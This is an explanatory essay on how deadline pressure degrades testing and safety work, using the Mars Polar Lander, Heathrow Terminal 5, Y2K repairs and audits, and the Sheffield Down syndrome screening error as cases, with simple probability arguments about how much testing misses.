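# How deadline-driven crash programs affect the quality of safety work

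## Crash programs and defects that surface late

A crash program adds people, money and hours to an effort so that it finishes by a fixed date. Governments and companies have run crash programs to repair computer code before the year 2000, to review medicines within a legal time limit, to comply with new rules on the day they took effect, and to test AI models ahead of a launch. Each involves safety work, which means finding faults, repairing them, and checking that the repairs hold. This work often falls in the last weeks before the deadline. Engineers have long asked whether the time pressure makes it worse and leaves faults that nobody notices until later, but the question is hard to settle.

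The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander illustrates the problem. In June 1998, seven months before launch, technicians unfolded the craft's three legs to test its landing system. Each leg carried a sensor to detect touchdown so that the engines would shut off immediately. The sensors gave no signal during the test because of an error in a wiring drawing. After the team corrected the wiring, technicians pushed up on the footpads by hand, and the sensors responded. Nobody repeated the leg deployment, which was the only way to test the wiring, the jolt of the opening legs and the software together.

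The Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting as it reached Mars on December 3, 1999. It sent no data during its descent, so the cause of its loss can only be inferred. In *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, expressed little doubt that the jolt of the legs produced a false touchdown signal and the software shut the engines down while the craft was still in the air. The board also described a project short of time and money, on which much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods and a few worked 80.

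The lander's software contained a latent defect, a fault that is present at delivery but appears only later, under conditions nobody tested. Poor repairs are one source of such defects. A shallow fix passes the current check but leaves the underlying fault in place or postpones it, as when a crew silences an alarm without repairing the failing pump. A bad fix introduces a new fault, as did the Year 2000 patch that interrupted a US spy-satellite system. That patch was tested only in sections, which the spokesman in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) attributed to the need to keep the system running rather than to a lack of time. The lander's wiring repair was correct but incompletely checked, so it was neither a shallow fix nor a bad one.

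Time pressure means having less time than the task seems to need. A team with two years to do three months' work has a deadline but no time pressure.

### Why checking suffers first

Testing needs something to test, so it comes at the end. When an earlier stage runs late, the next stage can start late. The last stage has only the date after it. Suppose a team plans a 20-week project, and building takes four weeks longer than expected:

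| Stage | Planned weeks | Weeks after the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 4 | 4 |
| Building | 10 | 14 |
| Testing | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The delay equals a fifth of the schedule but two-thirds of the time planned for testing. Some developers knowingly take shortcuts, for reasons that researchers have tried to model, but in this example the team loses testing time just by keeping the deadline, without anyone deciding that testing matters less.

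The loss is larger than the table shows, because teams also have to use testing time to repair the faults they find. A team that finds a serious fault on the eighth of its last ten working days has two days to repair it and little chance to rerun the earlier tests. With so little time, a shallow fix is tempting and a bad fix is likely to go unnoticed.

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book on software projects, that if a team allows too little time for system testing, "no one is aware of schedule trouble until almost the delivery date." He advised giving half the schedule to testing. In a twenty-week project that would be ten weeks, and a four-week slip would still leave six. *Riding the bow wave* (2013), a commentary on the book, connects the warning to programs that protect their delivery date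 by putting work off, which leaves a large amount to do at the end.

The opening of Terminal 5 at London's Heathrow airport closely resembled the pattern in the table. The airport's owner, BAA, finished the building late, but British Airways, which was to operate the terminal, kept to the opening date of March 27, 2008. According to The Register's *MPs decry Heathrow T5 fiasco* (2008), the airline later admitted that it should not have absorbed the building delays by cutting the time for testing and for familiarizing staff with the terminal. Building's *Select committee accuse BAA chief executive Colin Matthews of 'ignorance'* reports that the airline's chief executive, Willie Walsh, told a parliamentary committee much the same. The failures at the opening affected 36,584 passengers, and staff had to sort 23,205 bags by hand.

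British Airways maintained that delaying the opening would have cost significantly more than the failures did, according to Mahlong (2008), in *Lack of training causes BA fiasco*. The argument is reasonable, although the airline had an obvious interest in making it. A rushed job can be worse than an unhurried one and still be the better choice if waiting is expensive enough.

Teams launching spacecraft to Mars have even less freedom, since the launch window lasts about a month and comes about every 26 months. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), by outside reviewers, explains that the launch date fixes the schedule, the rocket fixes the weight, and the chosen instruments fix the performance. In the missions they studied, the cost was fixed too. Only the safety margins and the risk can still change, so when something goes wrong, the margins shrink and the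 risk grows. The reviewers advised that a team should not launch if it is not ready.

Cuts to testing are hard to see. Anyone can notice a missing feature on delivery day, but a product looks the same whether or not someone has tested it. Two weeks before Terminal 5 opened, BAA's strategy director said that its baggage system would work perfectly on the first day.

Reviewers examined the Polar Lander more carefully, but the outcome was no better. After NASA lost its sister craft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior technical experts to work out how the landing might fail, and they listed a premature touchdown signal as one possibility. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, then described the software's design and testing, and the experts had no remaining concerns. They had identified the right failure but accepted the contractor's description of the testing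 in place of a test.

### How much a shorter test misses

Suppose a fault causes a failure in a fraction *p* of uses. A single trial then misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that *n* trials all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 uses, 300 trials give about a 26% chance of seeing it, and 3,000 trials give about a 95% chance. In general, a 95% chance of seeing a fault requires about 3/*p* trials, where *p* is the probability that the fault appears in a single trial.

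If the team runs 100 trials each working day, cutting testing from six weeks to two reduces the number of trials from 3,000 to 1,000. The chance of catching the one-in-1,000 fault then falls from about 95% to 63%. The gap widens if setting up the tests and repairing faults takes seven working days on either schedule. Six weeks then leave time for 2,300 trials and a 90% chance of catching the fault, while two weeks leave time for only 300 trials and a 26% chance.

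The same formula applies to tests that find no failures. An accurate report of 300 trials without a failure rules out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only faults that appear more often than about once in 100 uses. A latent defect ten times rarer would probably have gone undetected, but it would cause about 1,000 failures if customers used the product a million times.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use, and often they do not. After the Terminal 5 opening, BAA suggested to MPs that its test baggage may have been "too uniform" compared with passengers' bags. If only an oddly shaped bag jams the belt, the fault will not appear in a trial with a thousand identical suitcases, and *p* in the formula, the failure rate under test conditions, would be zero for that fault.

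The Polar Lander's only full leg test had the same weakness, because the sensors had faulty wiring and could not send a false signal. *NASA orders sweeping changes after Mars failures* (Harwood, 2000) reports that engineers later ran five tests on a similar lander, which NASA was preparing for 2001, and the sensors tripped when the legs opened in four of them. Five tests are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate one properly wired deployment would have had about an 80% chance of producing the false signal, and two would have had a 96% chance of producing it at least once. One or two properly wired tests would therefore probably have been enough to find the fault, provided someone noticed what the signal did to the software.

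### What would count as evidence

Accidents like these show how haste could cause harm. They are poor evidence of how often it does, because boards of inquiry examine failures and rarely study rushed projects that worked. Harwood reported that NASA's science chief, Ed Weiler, made a similar point when he said NASA had lost $500 million of the roughly $18 billion worth of space hardware it had launched since 1992, which he called 97% success. But counting by dollars gives little weight to cheap missions, including the Mars project that Weiler conceded NASA had pushed too far. Of the six recent missions that NASA's outside reviewers compared, three failed.

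Better evidence would compare rushed and unrushed work of the same sort, counting later defects the same way in both groups, over the same length of use and with the same effort spent looking. Otherwise the counting itself can create a difference. By the formula above, a one-in-1,000 fault has a 26% chance of appearing within 300 uses and a 95% chance within 3,000, so of two equally faulty products, the more heavily used one will usually look worse. A publicized failure has a similar effect, because people then search harder for other faults in the same product.

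The comparison also has to account for the difficulty of each case, because hard cases tend to finish late. Suppose 2% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones later develop a defect, regardless of time pressure. If 80 of 100 cases finished early are easy, and 80 of 100 finished at the deadline are hard, the defect rate will be 3.6% for the early group and 8.4% for the deadline group. The deadline group's rate is more than twice as high only because it contains more hard cases.

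Of the six NASA missions, Mars Global Surveyor and Mars Pathfinder had launch windows as rigid as the Polar Lander's, and both succeeded, so a fixed date does not always lead to failure. Deep Space 1, a technology mission, was heading for excessive risk until its managers relaxed the performance requirements and postponed the launch by several months. Its success is consistent with the idea that time matters, but the failed missions differed in other ways too. The Climate Orbiter and Polar Lander together cost about $190 million, slightly less than Pathfinder alone, and carried about three times as much science. The reviewers judged the pair underfunded by at least 30% and their project manager competent but inexperienced. Six missions are far too few to separate these causes, and the effects of money and time partly overlap, since a larger budget would have paid for more people and shorter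 working weeks.

Besides difficult cases and tight budgets, other common explanations include weak enforcement and immature methods. An organization that expects no inspection may do superficial work however much notice it has. If so, its work should improve when inspectors arrive, even with the same deadline. If the methods are immature, nobody yet has a good test to run, and a few extra weeks would not produce one.

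Both immature methods and a lack of time affected Deep Space 2, a pair of small probes that traveled with the Polar Lander and were lost on the same day. The designers never ran a complete impact test of a probe inside its protective shell, because they had no suitable air gun. They also planned an impact test of a complete probe with its power on, but dropped it midway through the project, partly because of the schedule and partly because they had a better use for the test hardware. JPL's board could not establish why the probes were lost, so nobody can say whether the dropped test would have saved the mission.

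Inquiries are quickest to blame poor management. UK Parliament's *Heathrow Terminal 5* (2008), a summary of the committee's findings, attributed most of the problems at the opening either to poor communication between BAA and British Airways or to the airline's poor staff training and system testing. The MPs were astonished that the two companies thought to hold joint operations meetings only after problems began. More time would not necessarily have led to those meetings, but it would probably have helped with the training and testing, which the airline had cut short to keep its opening date. Keeping that date was also a management decision, so the time pressure was partly a result of how the companies ran the project.

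## Year 2000 repairs, 1996 to 1999

The year 2000 was a deadline that nobody could postpone, unlike the opening of Terminal 5, which British Airways could have delayed. For decades, programmers had saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so that 97 stood for 1997. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, explained in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for other federal agencies, that a computer using this format could not tell 2000 from 1900, or 2001 from 1901.

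The fault affected programs that subtracted, compared or sorted dates with two-digit years. In 1999, a program that subtracted the birth year from the current year would correctly calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 99 − 60 = 39. A year later, it would calculate the same person's age as 00 − 60 = −60. Leap years caused a smaller problem. Years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 2000 was the first such leap year since 1600. A program that treated every year ending in 00 as a non-leap year would reject February 29, 2000.

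Most repairs were simple, but there were a great many of them. Government systems were often 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented. One system could contain hundreds of programs, some with millions of lines of code. The work, known as remediation, meant searching all that code for dates and repairing whatever would mishandle them after 1999.

### Expansion and windowing

The more thorough repair was to expand the year to four digits, which removes the ambiguity but changes the stored data as well as the programs. If each record in a file holds the year in its 21st and 22nd characters, adding two digits moves everything after the year two places along, and any program written for the old layout will read the wrong characters. A team therefore has to convert the file and every program that uses it at about the same time, or write extra software to translate between the two formats. GAO warned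 that converting large databases to four digits would take a lot of time.

The other main repair, windowing, keeps the two-digit years and adds a rule for choosing the century. The programmer picks a cut-off, the pivot year *P*. For a stored year *yy*, the program then uses:

- 2000 + *yy* if *yy* is less than *P*
- 1900 + *yy* if *yy* is *P* or more

With a pivot of 50, the program reads 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049, and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999.

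Windowing was cheaper because it left the stored data unchanged. Programmers had to change only the logic that interpreted dates, and they could repair one program at a time while other programs went on using the same files. This also made it attractive to teams that were short of time.

Two digits can still distinguish only 100 years. A program with a pivot of 50 will read 2050 as 1950, so the repair only postpones the original fault by half a century. Some systems need a wider range from the start. No single pivot works for a pension fund with a member born in 1925 and a payment due in 2030, because the birth year needs a pivot of 25 or lower and the payment needs one above 30.

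Windowing is therefore a shallow fix, but it can be sensible for a program that its owner will replace well before the window closes. The risk is that the owner keeps the program longer than planned, and by then the people who chose the pivot may have left.

Different pivots can also conflict. ESJ's *Countdown to Year 2000*, a trade-press article about checking repairs, gives the example of one application with a pivot of 50 and another with a pivot of 35. Suppose a bank's lending program uses 50, its payments program uses 35, and the first sends the second a loan that falls due in the year "40":

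| Stored year | Lending program (pivot 50) | Payments program (pivot 35) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 34 | 2034 | 2034 |
| 40 | 2040 | 1940 |
| 49 | 2049 | 1949 |
| 60 | 1960 | 1960 |

The lending program records the loan as due in 2040, while the payments program treats it as decades overdue. The programs interpret 85 of the 100 possible two-digit years the same way, but differ on the 15 from 35 to 49. Each applies its own rule correctly, so each can pass every test its team runs on it alone. Even an end-to-end test, which runs all the systems together, will miss the conflict if the testers try only dates around the new year. Extra weeks of testing would help only if someone thought to enter a year such as 2040. The two teams could prevent the problem without any testing by agreeing to use the same pivot.

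### An early target

GAO divided the work into five phases. In the awareness phase, managers learned about the problem and appointed someone to run the program. During assessment, staff listed their systems, identified the "mission-critical" ones that the agency needed to do its main work, and decided what to repair first. During renovation, they repaired, replaced, or retired systems. They tested the repaired systems separately and together during validation, then put them into everyday use during implementation.

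GAO wanted agencies to finish renovation by mid-1998. It expected testing to take more than a year and to use over half of the program's resources, much as Brooks had advised for software projects in 1975. It also expected formal testing to catch only 80% to 90% of software errors. The rest would appear in daily use, so agencies needed to run their repaired systems for a while before 2000.

Many agencies were already behind. By the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 largest departments and agencies had finished assessment, and the other twelve accounted for about 70% of the expected cost. In January 1998 the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, moved the target for implementation from November 1999 to March 1999, according to a White House progress report. The Department of Defense (DoD) set its own target of December 1998 for mission-critical systems.

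The earlier target, the end of March 1999, protected time for testing. An agency that missed it by three months would still have six months left before the new year, whereas the same delay with a November target would run past the new year. But agencies also had to declare their systems ready long before the date change could show whether they were.

Federal agencies reported that 21% of their mission-critical systems were compliant in May 1997 and 99.9% in December 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of lessons from the effort. GAO defined a compliant system as one that could handle dates accurately in and between the 20th and 21st centuries, including leap years. Most of the increase came after September 1998. The figure was 50% that month and 61% in November, Government Executive (1998) reported. Representative Steve Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee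 that graded agencies on their progress, still gave the government a "D" that November and estimated that nearly a third of the systems would miss the March target at the current rate.

The percentage of systems reported as compliant can rise without any repairs. In August 1998, DoD had 2,965 mission-critical systems on its list and reported 42% of them, or about 1,245, as compliant. By February 1999 the list had shrunk to 2,387. If all the systems that left the list were noncompliant, the same 1,245 would have made up 52% of the shorter list. Some of the reduction was probably real progress, because DoD was planning to retire about 170 systems.

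### Systems certified without a test

In November 1997, DoD reported 430 mission-critical systems as Year 2000 compliant. The department's Inspector General audited a sample and published the results in June 1998 as report 98-147, *Year 2000 Certification of Mission-Critical DoD Information Technology Systems*. Only about 25% met the auditors' standard.

Press accounts disagree about what that standard was. Nextgov's *DOD reports more systems need Y2K fix* (1998) gives 25% as the share of systems that were compliant, while Route Fifty's *IG* (1999) gives it as the share that DoD had tested before certifying them. The DoD Inspector General's own *Guidance for the DoD Year 2000 Quarterly Report* (1999) later describes parts of the department as having reported systems as compliant without first meeting its certification criteria. The finding is therefore best read as meaning that DoD lacked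 adequate evidence for its claim about roughly 320 of the 430 systems, though some of them may have worked.

The 25% was also an estimate from a sample, although Route Fifty presented it as a count of all 430 systems. Neither article gives the sample size, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error. But even with a random sample of 40 systems, a result of 25% would suggest that the true share was below 40%. Unless the auditors picked out the worst systems, it is fairly safe to conclude that most lacked proper certification.

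According to Nextgov, some managers had certified systems without testing or inspecting them, and others had accepted another organization's word that a system was compliant. The rules may have encouraged this. George Ullrich, the acting director of the Defense Special Weapons Agency, which managed the nuclear stockpile, told the auditors that the first version of DoD's Year 2000 plan "did not require testing" and let managers certify their own systems with a checklist. Auditors found that Ullrich's agency had tested only one of its four mission-critical systems before declaring them ready. The Los Angeles Times' *Year 2000 Problem Plagues Pentagon* (1998) reported this 25% figure, which is separate from the 25% in report 98-147.

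The Inspector General understood the checklist differently. The DoD Inspector General's *Management of the Defense Information Systems Agency Year 2000 Program* (1998), which audited the agency against the same first plan, described the checklist as an aid to help owners make sure they had tested their systems thoroughly. If both sides were sincere, the plan was unclear on the most important point, which was what the checklist was for.

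The agency in that audit, DISA, ran much of the department's shared computing. The auditors examined 13 systems that DISA considered compliant and found that, for 10 of them, it had not tested the system, identified the other systems it exchanged data with, or completed a checklist. The auditors did not choose their sample statistically, so the result does not give a rate for the whole agency. Of the 24 managers they interviewed, 14 knew of neither DoD's plan nor DISA's. DISA objected that the audit's account of its systems was out of date, and the auditors agreed that DISA had improved since they began.

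In November 1997 the year 2000 was more than two years away, and a manager who had really repaired a system had time to test it, so lack of time does not explain these certifications very well. DoD officials gave other explanations. Bill Curtis, who led the department's Year 2000 work, told Nextgov that managers had been afraid to report any completion date later than December 1998 "because we 'shot' the messengers." Robert Lieberman, the assistant inspector general for audit, thought that many managers did not know what "compliant" meant and that DoD had assumed nobody would care about the numbers.

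By Curtis's explanation, the deadline was still at fault, but for distorting the reports rather than rushing the repairs. If Lieberman's explanation was right, clearer rules and closer inspection should have improved the reports even though the date stayed the same, and that is roughly what happened. After report 98-147, DoD began requiring two people to certify each system and rewrote its plan. Between May and August 1998, the number of systems it expected to miss the March 1999 target rose from 34 to 69, and the number at least two months behind schedule rose from 9 to 51. Officials attributed part of the increase to more candid reporting.

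Reporting problems were also less common in later audits. The DoD Inspector General counted them in 79 of 142 audits and reviews (56%) from August 1997 to December 1998, and in 10 of 43 (23%) in a second group from October 1998 to February 1999. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the auditors may have looked at different things. Still, time pressure was increasing, so it does not easily explain the improvement.

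The problem extended beyond the military. After checking a small sample, inspectors from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General called the department's count of compliant systems misleading (*Department Is Working to Improve Accuracy of Reporting Y2K Compliance Status*, March 31, 1999).

### Ready products on unready mainframes

A correct figure can also mislead. DISA operated 16 centers whose mainframe computers served the armed forces and defense agencies. Each user's work ran in its own section of a mainframe, called a domain, which held the user's application and data, an operating system and supporting products. In April 1998 DISA reported that 60% of about 2,000 software products were ready for the year 2000. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Defense Megacenters Year 2000 Program* (1998) reports that none of the domains at the sites the auditors visited were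 ready.

A domain is ready only if every product in it is ready. If each product has a 60% chance of being ready, independently of the others, a domain with ten products has a chance of 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Even if 98% of products were ready, a domain with 100 of them would have only a 13% chance. These figures are not exact, because real domains shared many products, but they illustrate how most products can be ready while no domain is.

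Another weakness of DISA's measure was that it counted a product as ready when a compliant version was available, even if the center had not installed it. To install it, the center had to work with the military offices that wrote the applications, and some applications still depended on older versions. The centers and those offices had not coordinated their schedules. In its reports to the budget office, DoD listed all the centers together as one of DISA's 60 mission-critical systems, which made the difficulty even less visible.

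The Inspector General's recommendations dealt mainly with responsibility and reporting. DISA agreed to report on whole domains, and the Secretary of Defense ordered funding stopped for any user who had not signed a test agreement with DISA by October 1, 1998. These measures could help without extending the schedule.

Time limited the testing. The centers planned to test their standard software but were relying on vendors' assurances for much of the rest, including the hardware. When the auditors recommended comprehensive tests, DISA replied that it had too little time and too few resources to test every product, and would work with its customers to choose which ones to test. Part of the shortage came from another project. DISA was also merging the 16 centers into six over 14 months, starting in April 1998, and the auditors expected this to put more strain on its programmers.

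DISA also put off contingency planning, which means deciding how to carry on if a system fails. Of 30 systems in the auditors' sample that would still be in use in 2000, 27 had no written plan. The program manager argued that writing plans before October 1998 would take people away from repairs. The trade-off was real, but a team that expects to test only some of its products needs contingency plans more.

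The Department of Defense (DoD) wanted all its managers to understand the Year 2000 problem by December 1996, but in September 1998 auditors were still finding some who did not. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1998), the late start was forcing DoD to run its tests of systems, tests of functions and operational evaluations at nearly the same time. Normally a team tests the parts first. If it tests everything at once and then has to repair a part, it may have to repeat the larger test as well. The 20-week project described earlier lost testing time in the same way, but here the loss affected a whole department.

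### Faults that the repairs introduced

ESJ reported two estimates of how often Year 2000 repairs introduced new faults. Capers Jones, who chaired the consulting firm Software Productivity Research, calculated that repaired code in COBOL, a language common in old business systems, contained at least one defect for every 144 lines. By Jones's figures, the average program under repair in late 1998 contained almost 800 defects, most of them bad fixes rather than dates that programmers had missed. Steve Angelo, a vice president of the software company Reasoning, said that even the best programmer typically makes three errors in every 100 changes.

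Both men had a financial interest in stressing the danger, since Angelo's company sold inspections of repaired code and Jones's sold advice about software quality and cost. The article also described several other companies' checking tools, and it put the extra cost to American companies at between $98 billion and $188 billion. Either estimate could still be right, but neither estimate came with enough detail for an outsider to check it.

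One estimate is of errors per line of code, and the other is of errors per change. One error per 144 lines is about 0.7 per 100 lines. At three errors per 100 changes, programmers would have to make about 23 changes in every 100 lines to introduce that many errors. This seems high for a repair that affects only the code dealing with dates. Jones may have been counting older faults too, or one of the rates may be wrong.

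Neither figure shows that haste caused the errors. Angelo was describing what good programmers typically do and didn't mention a deadline, and Jones gave no rate for similar work at a normal pace. If the error rate per change is constant, a large enough repair program will produce thousands of bad fixes however much time it has. The shortage of time matters more at the next stage, testing. GAO expected formal testing to catch 80% to 90% of errors. At that rate, 80 to 160 of Jones's 800 defects would remain in an average program, and more would remain with less testing.

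The kind of test also matters. Many teams relied on regression tests, which check that a program still does what it did before a change. Phil Carrai, president of the software company McCabe & Associates, estimated in Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1998) that these tests typically run less than 20% of a program's date logic. As with the test baggage at Terminal 5, repeating the tests would not reveal faults in the parts they missed. Carrai recommended tools that record which lines of code a test has run. His company sold such tools, along with audits at $50,000 for 250,000 lines of code, and he acknowledged his bias.

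### What independent checks found

In independent verification and validation (IV&V), people who did not make the repairs check them. Besides running tests, they can read the repaired code and look for date fields that the original team missed. A reader who compares two programs can notice that one uses a pivot of 50 and the other a pivot of 35, without having to think of testing the year 2040.

In 1997 GAO said only that agencies "may consider" independent verification and validation (IV&V), and that an agency's own quality staff and auditors could do it. The DoD Inspector General asked for firmer requirements in report 98-147, and the department agreed. But many agencies were still checking systems after declaring them compliant. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999), testimony given to Congress two weeks after the March 1999 target, said that not every system reported as compliant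 had completed IV&V. Reviewers had found serious problems in some systems that agencies had already counted as finished.

The testimony also covered work that no agency could complete alone. End-to-end testing was unfinished and in some cases had barely begun. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, depended on 78 mission-critical systems run by outside contractors, and 23 of those systems were not yet compliant at the end of March. The early target was useful even though agencies missed it, because it left them nine months to deal with the problems the reviewers found.

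GAO later listed independent reviews among the practices that helped the government through the date change, when most reported federal errors were minor. Its evidence came largely from meetings with people who ran the effort and from agencies' own accounts of what they had learned. GAO did not assess the validity of those accounts, and it had spent three years urging agencies to adopt many of these practices. Its conclusion is plausible because reviewers did find faults while there was time to repair them, but GAO did not establish how many failures the reviews prevented.

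When the DoD Inspector General compared the department's February 1999 report with the figures that its component organizations had submitted, auditors found 40 discrepancies. Staff had made 36 of them by copying figures by hand in a hurry, and the other four were apparently rounding differences. DoD's remedy was to compile the next report from a database. The November 1998 report was worse, omitting at least 21 mission-critical systems, but the auditors judged that the errors in both reports were too small to distort the overall picture. They checked whether DoD had added up its components' claims correctly but did not test whether the systems worked.

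Some of those claims were still wrong in December 1999, when the Inspector General concluded that a Navy office had incorrectly certified all the medical devices in its deployable hospitals as free of Year 2000 problems (Nextgov, *Navy Fleet Hospitals face Y2K risk*, 1999). The Navy had ten such hospitals and less than a month to recheck the devices.

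## Year 2000 failures and what caused them, 2000 to 2020

The date change caused few serious failures. GAO found that federal agencies quickly repaired the significant ones or switched to a contingency plan. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), reported hundreds of faults around the world but no major disruption.

The true number of faults was almost certainly higher. The committee pointed out that companies and governments had no reason to publicize a fault they could quietly repair. A center set up under the United Nations collected official reports. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Brazil, reported no incidents to it, although reliable news services had described many there. The committee could not verify every item on its list, so a few may have had nothing to do with dates.

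Some faults occurred because the owners had never repaired their systems, some because they had installed a bad fix, and some because the repair worked only for a while. Owners who made no repair may have run out of time, but they may also have been unaware of the problem or not cared about it.

### Systems that nobody had repaired

Much of Medicare's Year 2000 trouble came from the doctors and hospitals that submitted claims, although its contractors had been behind on their own repairs in March 1999. By mid-February 2000, 45 contractors had received at least 50,475 claims with service dates of 1900 or 2099, from 872 senders. An official at the agency that ran Medicare told GAO that most of these claims came from providers that had not upgraded their systems. The contractors returned the claims, which delayed payment.

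Some shops had failed to install a free upgrade to their card-payment software, which then charged customers repeatedly for one purchase. In the lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017), an engineer who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's Year 2000 services, says the charges recurred daily until the upgrade was installed. Lack of time is a poor explanation, because the upgrade already existed and cost nothing.

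The leap-year fault appeared on February 29. Louisiana's system for checking patients' coverage under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, rejected the date as invalid and was down for about ten hours. The state had other ways to check and believed that nobody should have gone without care. Thomas observed that programmers who thought every fourth year was a leap year got 2000 right by accident, while some better-informed ones got it wrong. A tester could have caught the Louisiana fault quickly by entering that one date.

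### The satellite patch

A repair caused the Pentagon's most serious Year 2000 failure. Shortly after midnight Greenwich Mean Time, early in the evening of December 31 in Washington, a ground computer belonging to the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that operates US spy satellites, stopped processing the satellites' images. The satellites were working normally.

Engineers wrote a Year 2000 patch for a Pentagon computer in several sections and tested each one separately, but the sections did not work together. Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon said on January 13, 2000, that officials had not run an end-to-end test because it required shutting the computer down temporarily and they wanted to keep it running, Deseret News reported. Another month of testing the sections separately would not have revealed the mismatch.

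Bacon said the outage lasted several hours, until a backup system was ready. The backup gave the Pentagon about half its normal capacity at first and about 90% by Sunday night, January 2, when engineers finished repairing the main computer. The Chicago Tribune reported that the failure had almost completely blinded the photographic satellites for nearly three days. Bacon denied this, and the Tribune's Washington bureau chief replied that the paper stood by what multiple sources had told it.

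Other accounts fall between the two. *Blind Spy* (Randle, 2000), a Voice of America report, reports that Bacon conceded that one or more important systems were blind for several hours and partly impaired for more than two days. *Y2K Redux* (Neumann, 2020), a list of date failures kept by a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, describes two and a half hours without any data, followed by several days with only "a trickle" from five satellites. The accounts therefore disagree mainly about how well the backup worked, not how long the repair took. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the Pentagon kept the details secret.

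Bacon argued that the interruption was no worse than those that weather and other problems caused fairly regularly. If so, the Pentagon could probably have tolerated a planned shutdown of similar length to run a full test on a quiet day, with engineers standing by. The failure came on a weekend when US intelligence agencies were on heightened alert. John Pike, an intelligence expert at the Federation of American Scientists, told Randle that the failure would have been a real problem during a major military crisis.

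A team that finished its patch a year early would have had more quiet days to choose from, so a shortage of time may have mattered indirectly, although Bacon did not cite one.

### Other repairs that caused failures

Several other bad fixes disrupted everyday services. A Year 2000 software update at the telephone company Ameritech put so many errors into the government listings in Milwaukee's phone book that the company agreed to reprint the section and deliver it by hand. In Manatee County, Florida, Year 2000 repairs made a new billing system print bills with incorrect and unrelated data. About 20,000 customers got their corrected bills a month late.

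The cause was not always obvious. Neumann's list first attributes the failure of the Berlin fire department's dispatching system to faulty network cards. A later entry attributes it to a Year 2000 repair that failed because of how dates used leading zeros.

None of these accounts shows that the programmers were rushed. The link between haste and failure is clearer in a case Thomas mentions, in which an attempted "last second fix" delayed flights along the US East Coast. He gives no details of the fix, so it is unclear whether a few more days would have prevented the delays.

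Thomas also described a less visible kind of harm. Many companies replaced their old software instead of repairing it, and most of them added new features. The projects ran late, and some companies still had testing to do at the end of 1999 and cut it short. When the new systems failed later, few people connected the failures with the year 2000. One Australian utility could no longer collect direct debits, issue accurate bills or monitor its own finances. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

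These failures closely resemble the 20-week project described earlier. They also suggest that lists of date faults understate the harm done by the deadline, because a new billing system can fail without any error in its dates. But Thomas blamed the wider group of failures on haste or on "incompetent or malicious staff", and did not estimate how many had each cause. He knew the utility's circumstances well because he was an expert witness in its court case, but it is only one case.

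### The Sheffield screening error

The most serious documented harm came from a program that estimated the risk of Down syndrome in pregnancy. The immunology department of the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, developed the program in 1988 and used it to screen women for nine hospitals. In the University of Glasgow thesis *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, Chozos reconstructs what happened from the official inquiry.

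The program started with the risk for a woman of the mother's age at delivery. It then adjusted that risk with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common her blood results are in affected pregnancies than in unaffected ones:

final odds = odds from age × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman's age puts her risk at 1 in 300, and her blood results double it to 1 in 150. Most screening centers set their cut-off between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, so she would count as high-risk. Her doctor would offer amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus that causes a miscarriage in about 1 in 200 cases. If the program used the risk for a much younger woman, say 1 in 1,000, the same blood results would give 1 in 500, and she would count as low-risk.

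From January 2000 the program got the mother's age wrong. It had accepted due dates in 2000 since the previous summer without any reported trouble, so the fault probably lay in how it handled the date of the test. When a technician later corrected two women's dates of birth, one of them by a couple of years, the calculated risk did not change, so the program had apparently stopped using the women's real ages. *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* (Herbert, 2000) reports that one 32-year-old was told her risk was 1 in 570 when it was really 1 in 150.

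The laboratory tested about 4,000 women between January 4 and May 24 and wrongly told about 150 of them that they were at low risk. Chozos gives the final number as 158. Most women get a low-risk result anyway, so no single report looked suspicious. The 158 errors averaged slightly less than one per hospital per week across nine hospitals over 20 weeks.

Even so, a nurse at one of the other hospitals noticed within two weeks that too few women were getting high-risk results and phoned the laboratory. Soon afterward she found an older woman whom the program had rated low-risk, although women over 35 were supposed to count as high-risk automatically. A member of the laboratory staff then checked with the colleague who had tested the program for the year 2000 in the previous couple of weeks, who said the tests had gone well. The laboratory looked no further and did not enter the case in its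 log of abnormal results.

By spring, a midwife at another hospital had the same concern. She phoned several times before putting it in writing in May. An audit that a laboratory technician had requested in April had still not taken place. When the results reached the head of the department on May 18, he did not realize what they were. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, the hospital had explained the odd results as "a different mixture of women coming through".

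The two corrected dates of birth and the audit finally made staff suspect the software. Once they reached the program's original author, he logged in, found the fault and corrected it within 37 minutes. Finding the women who had received wrong results took about 12 more hours.

Chozos reports two births of children with Down syndrome and two late abortions, which fits the four missed cases on Neumann's list, but The Independent reports four births and two abortions. Thomas's account differs on the discovery, saying that a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down syndrome. This can hardly be right, because the women were still between 18 and 35 weeks pregnant when the hospital contacted them.

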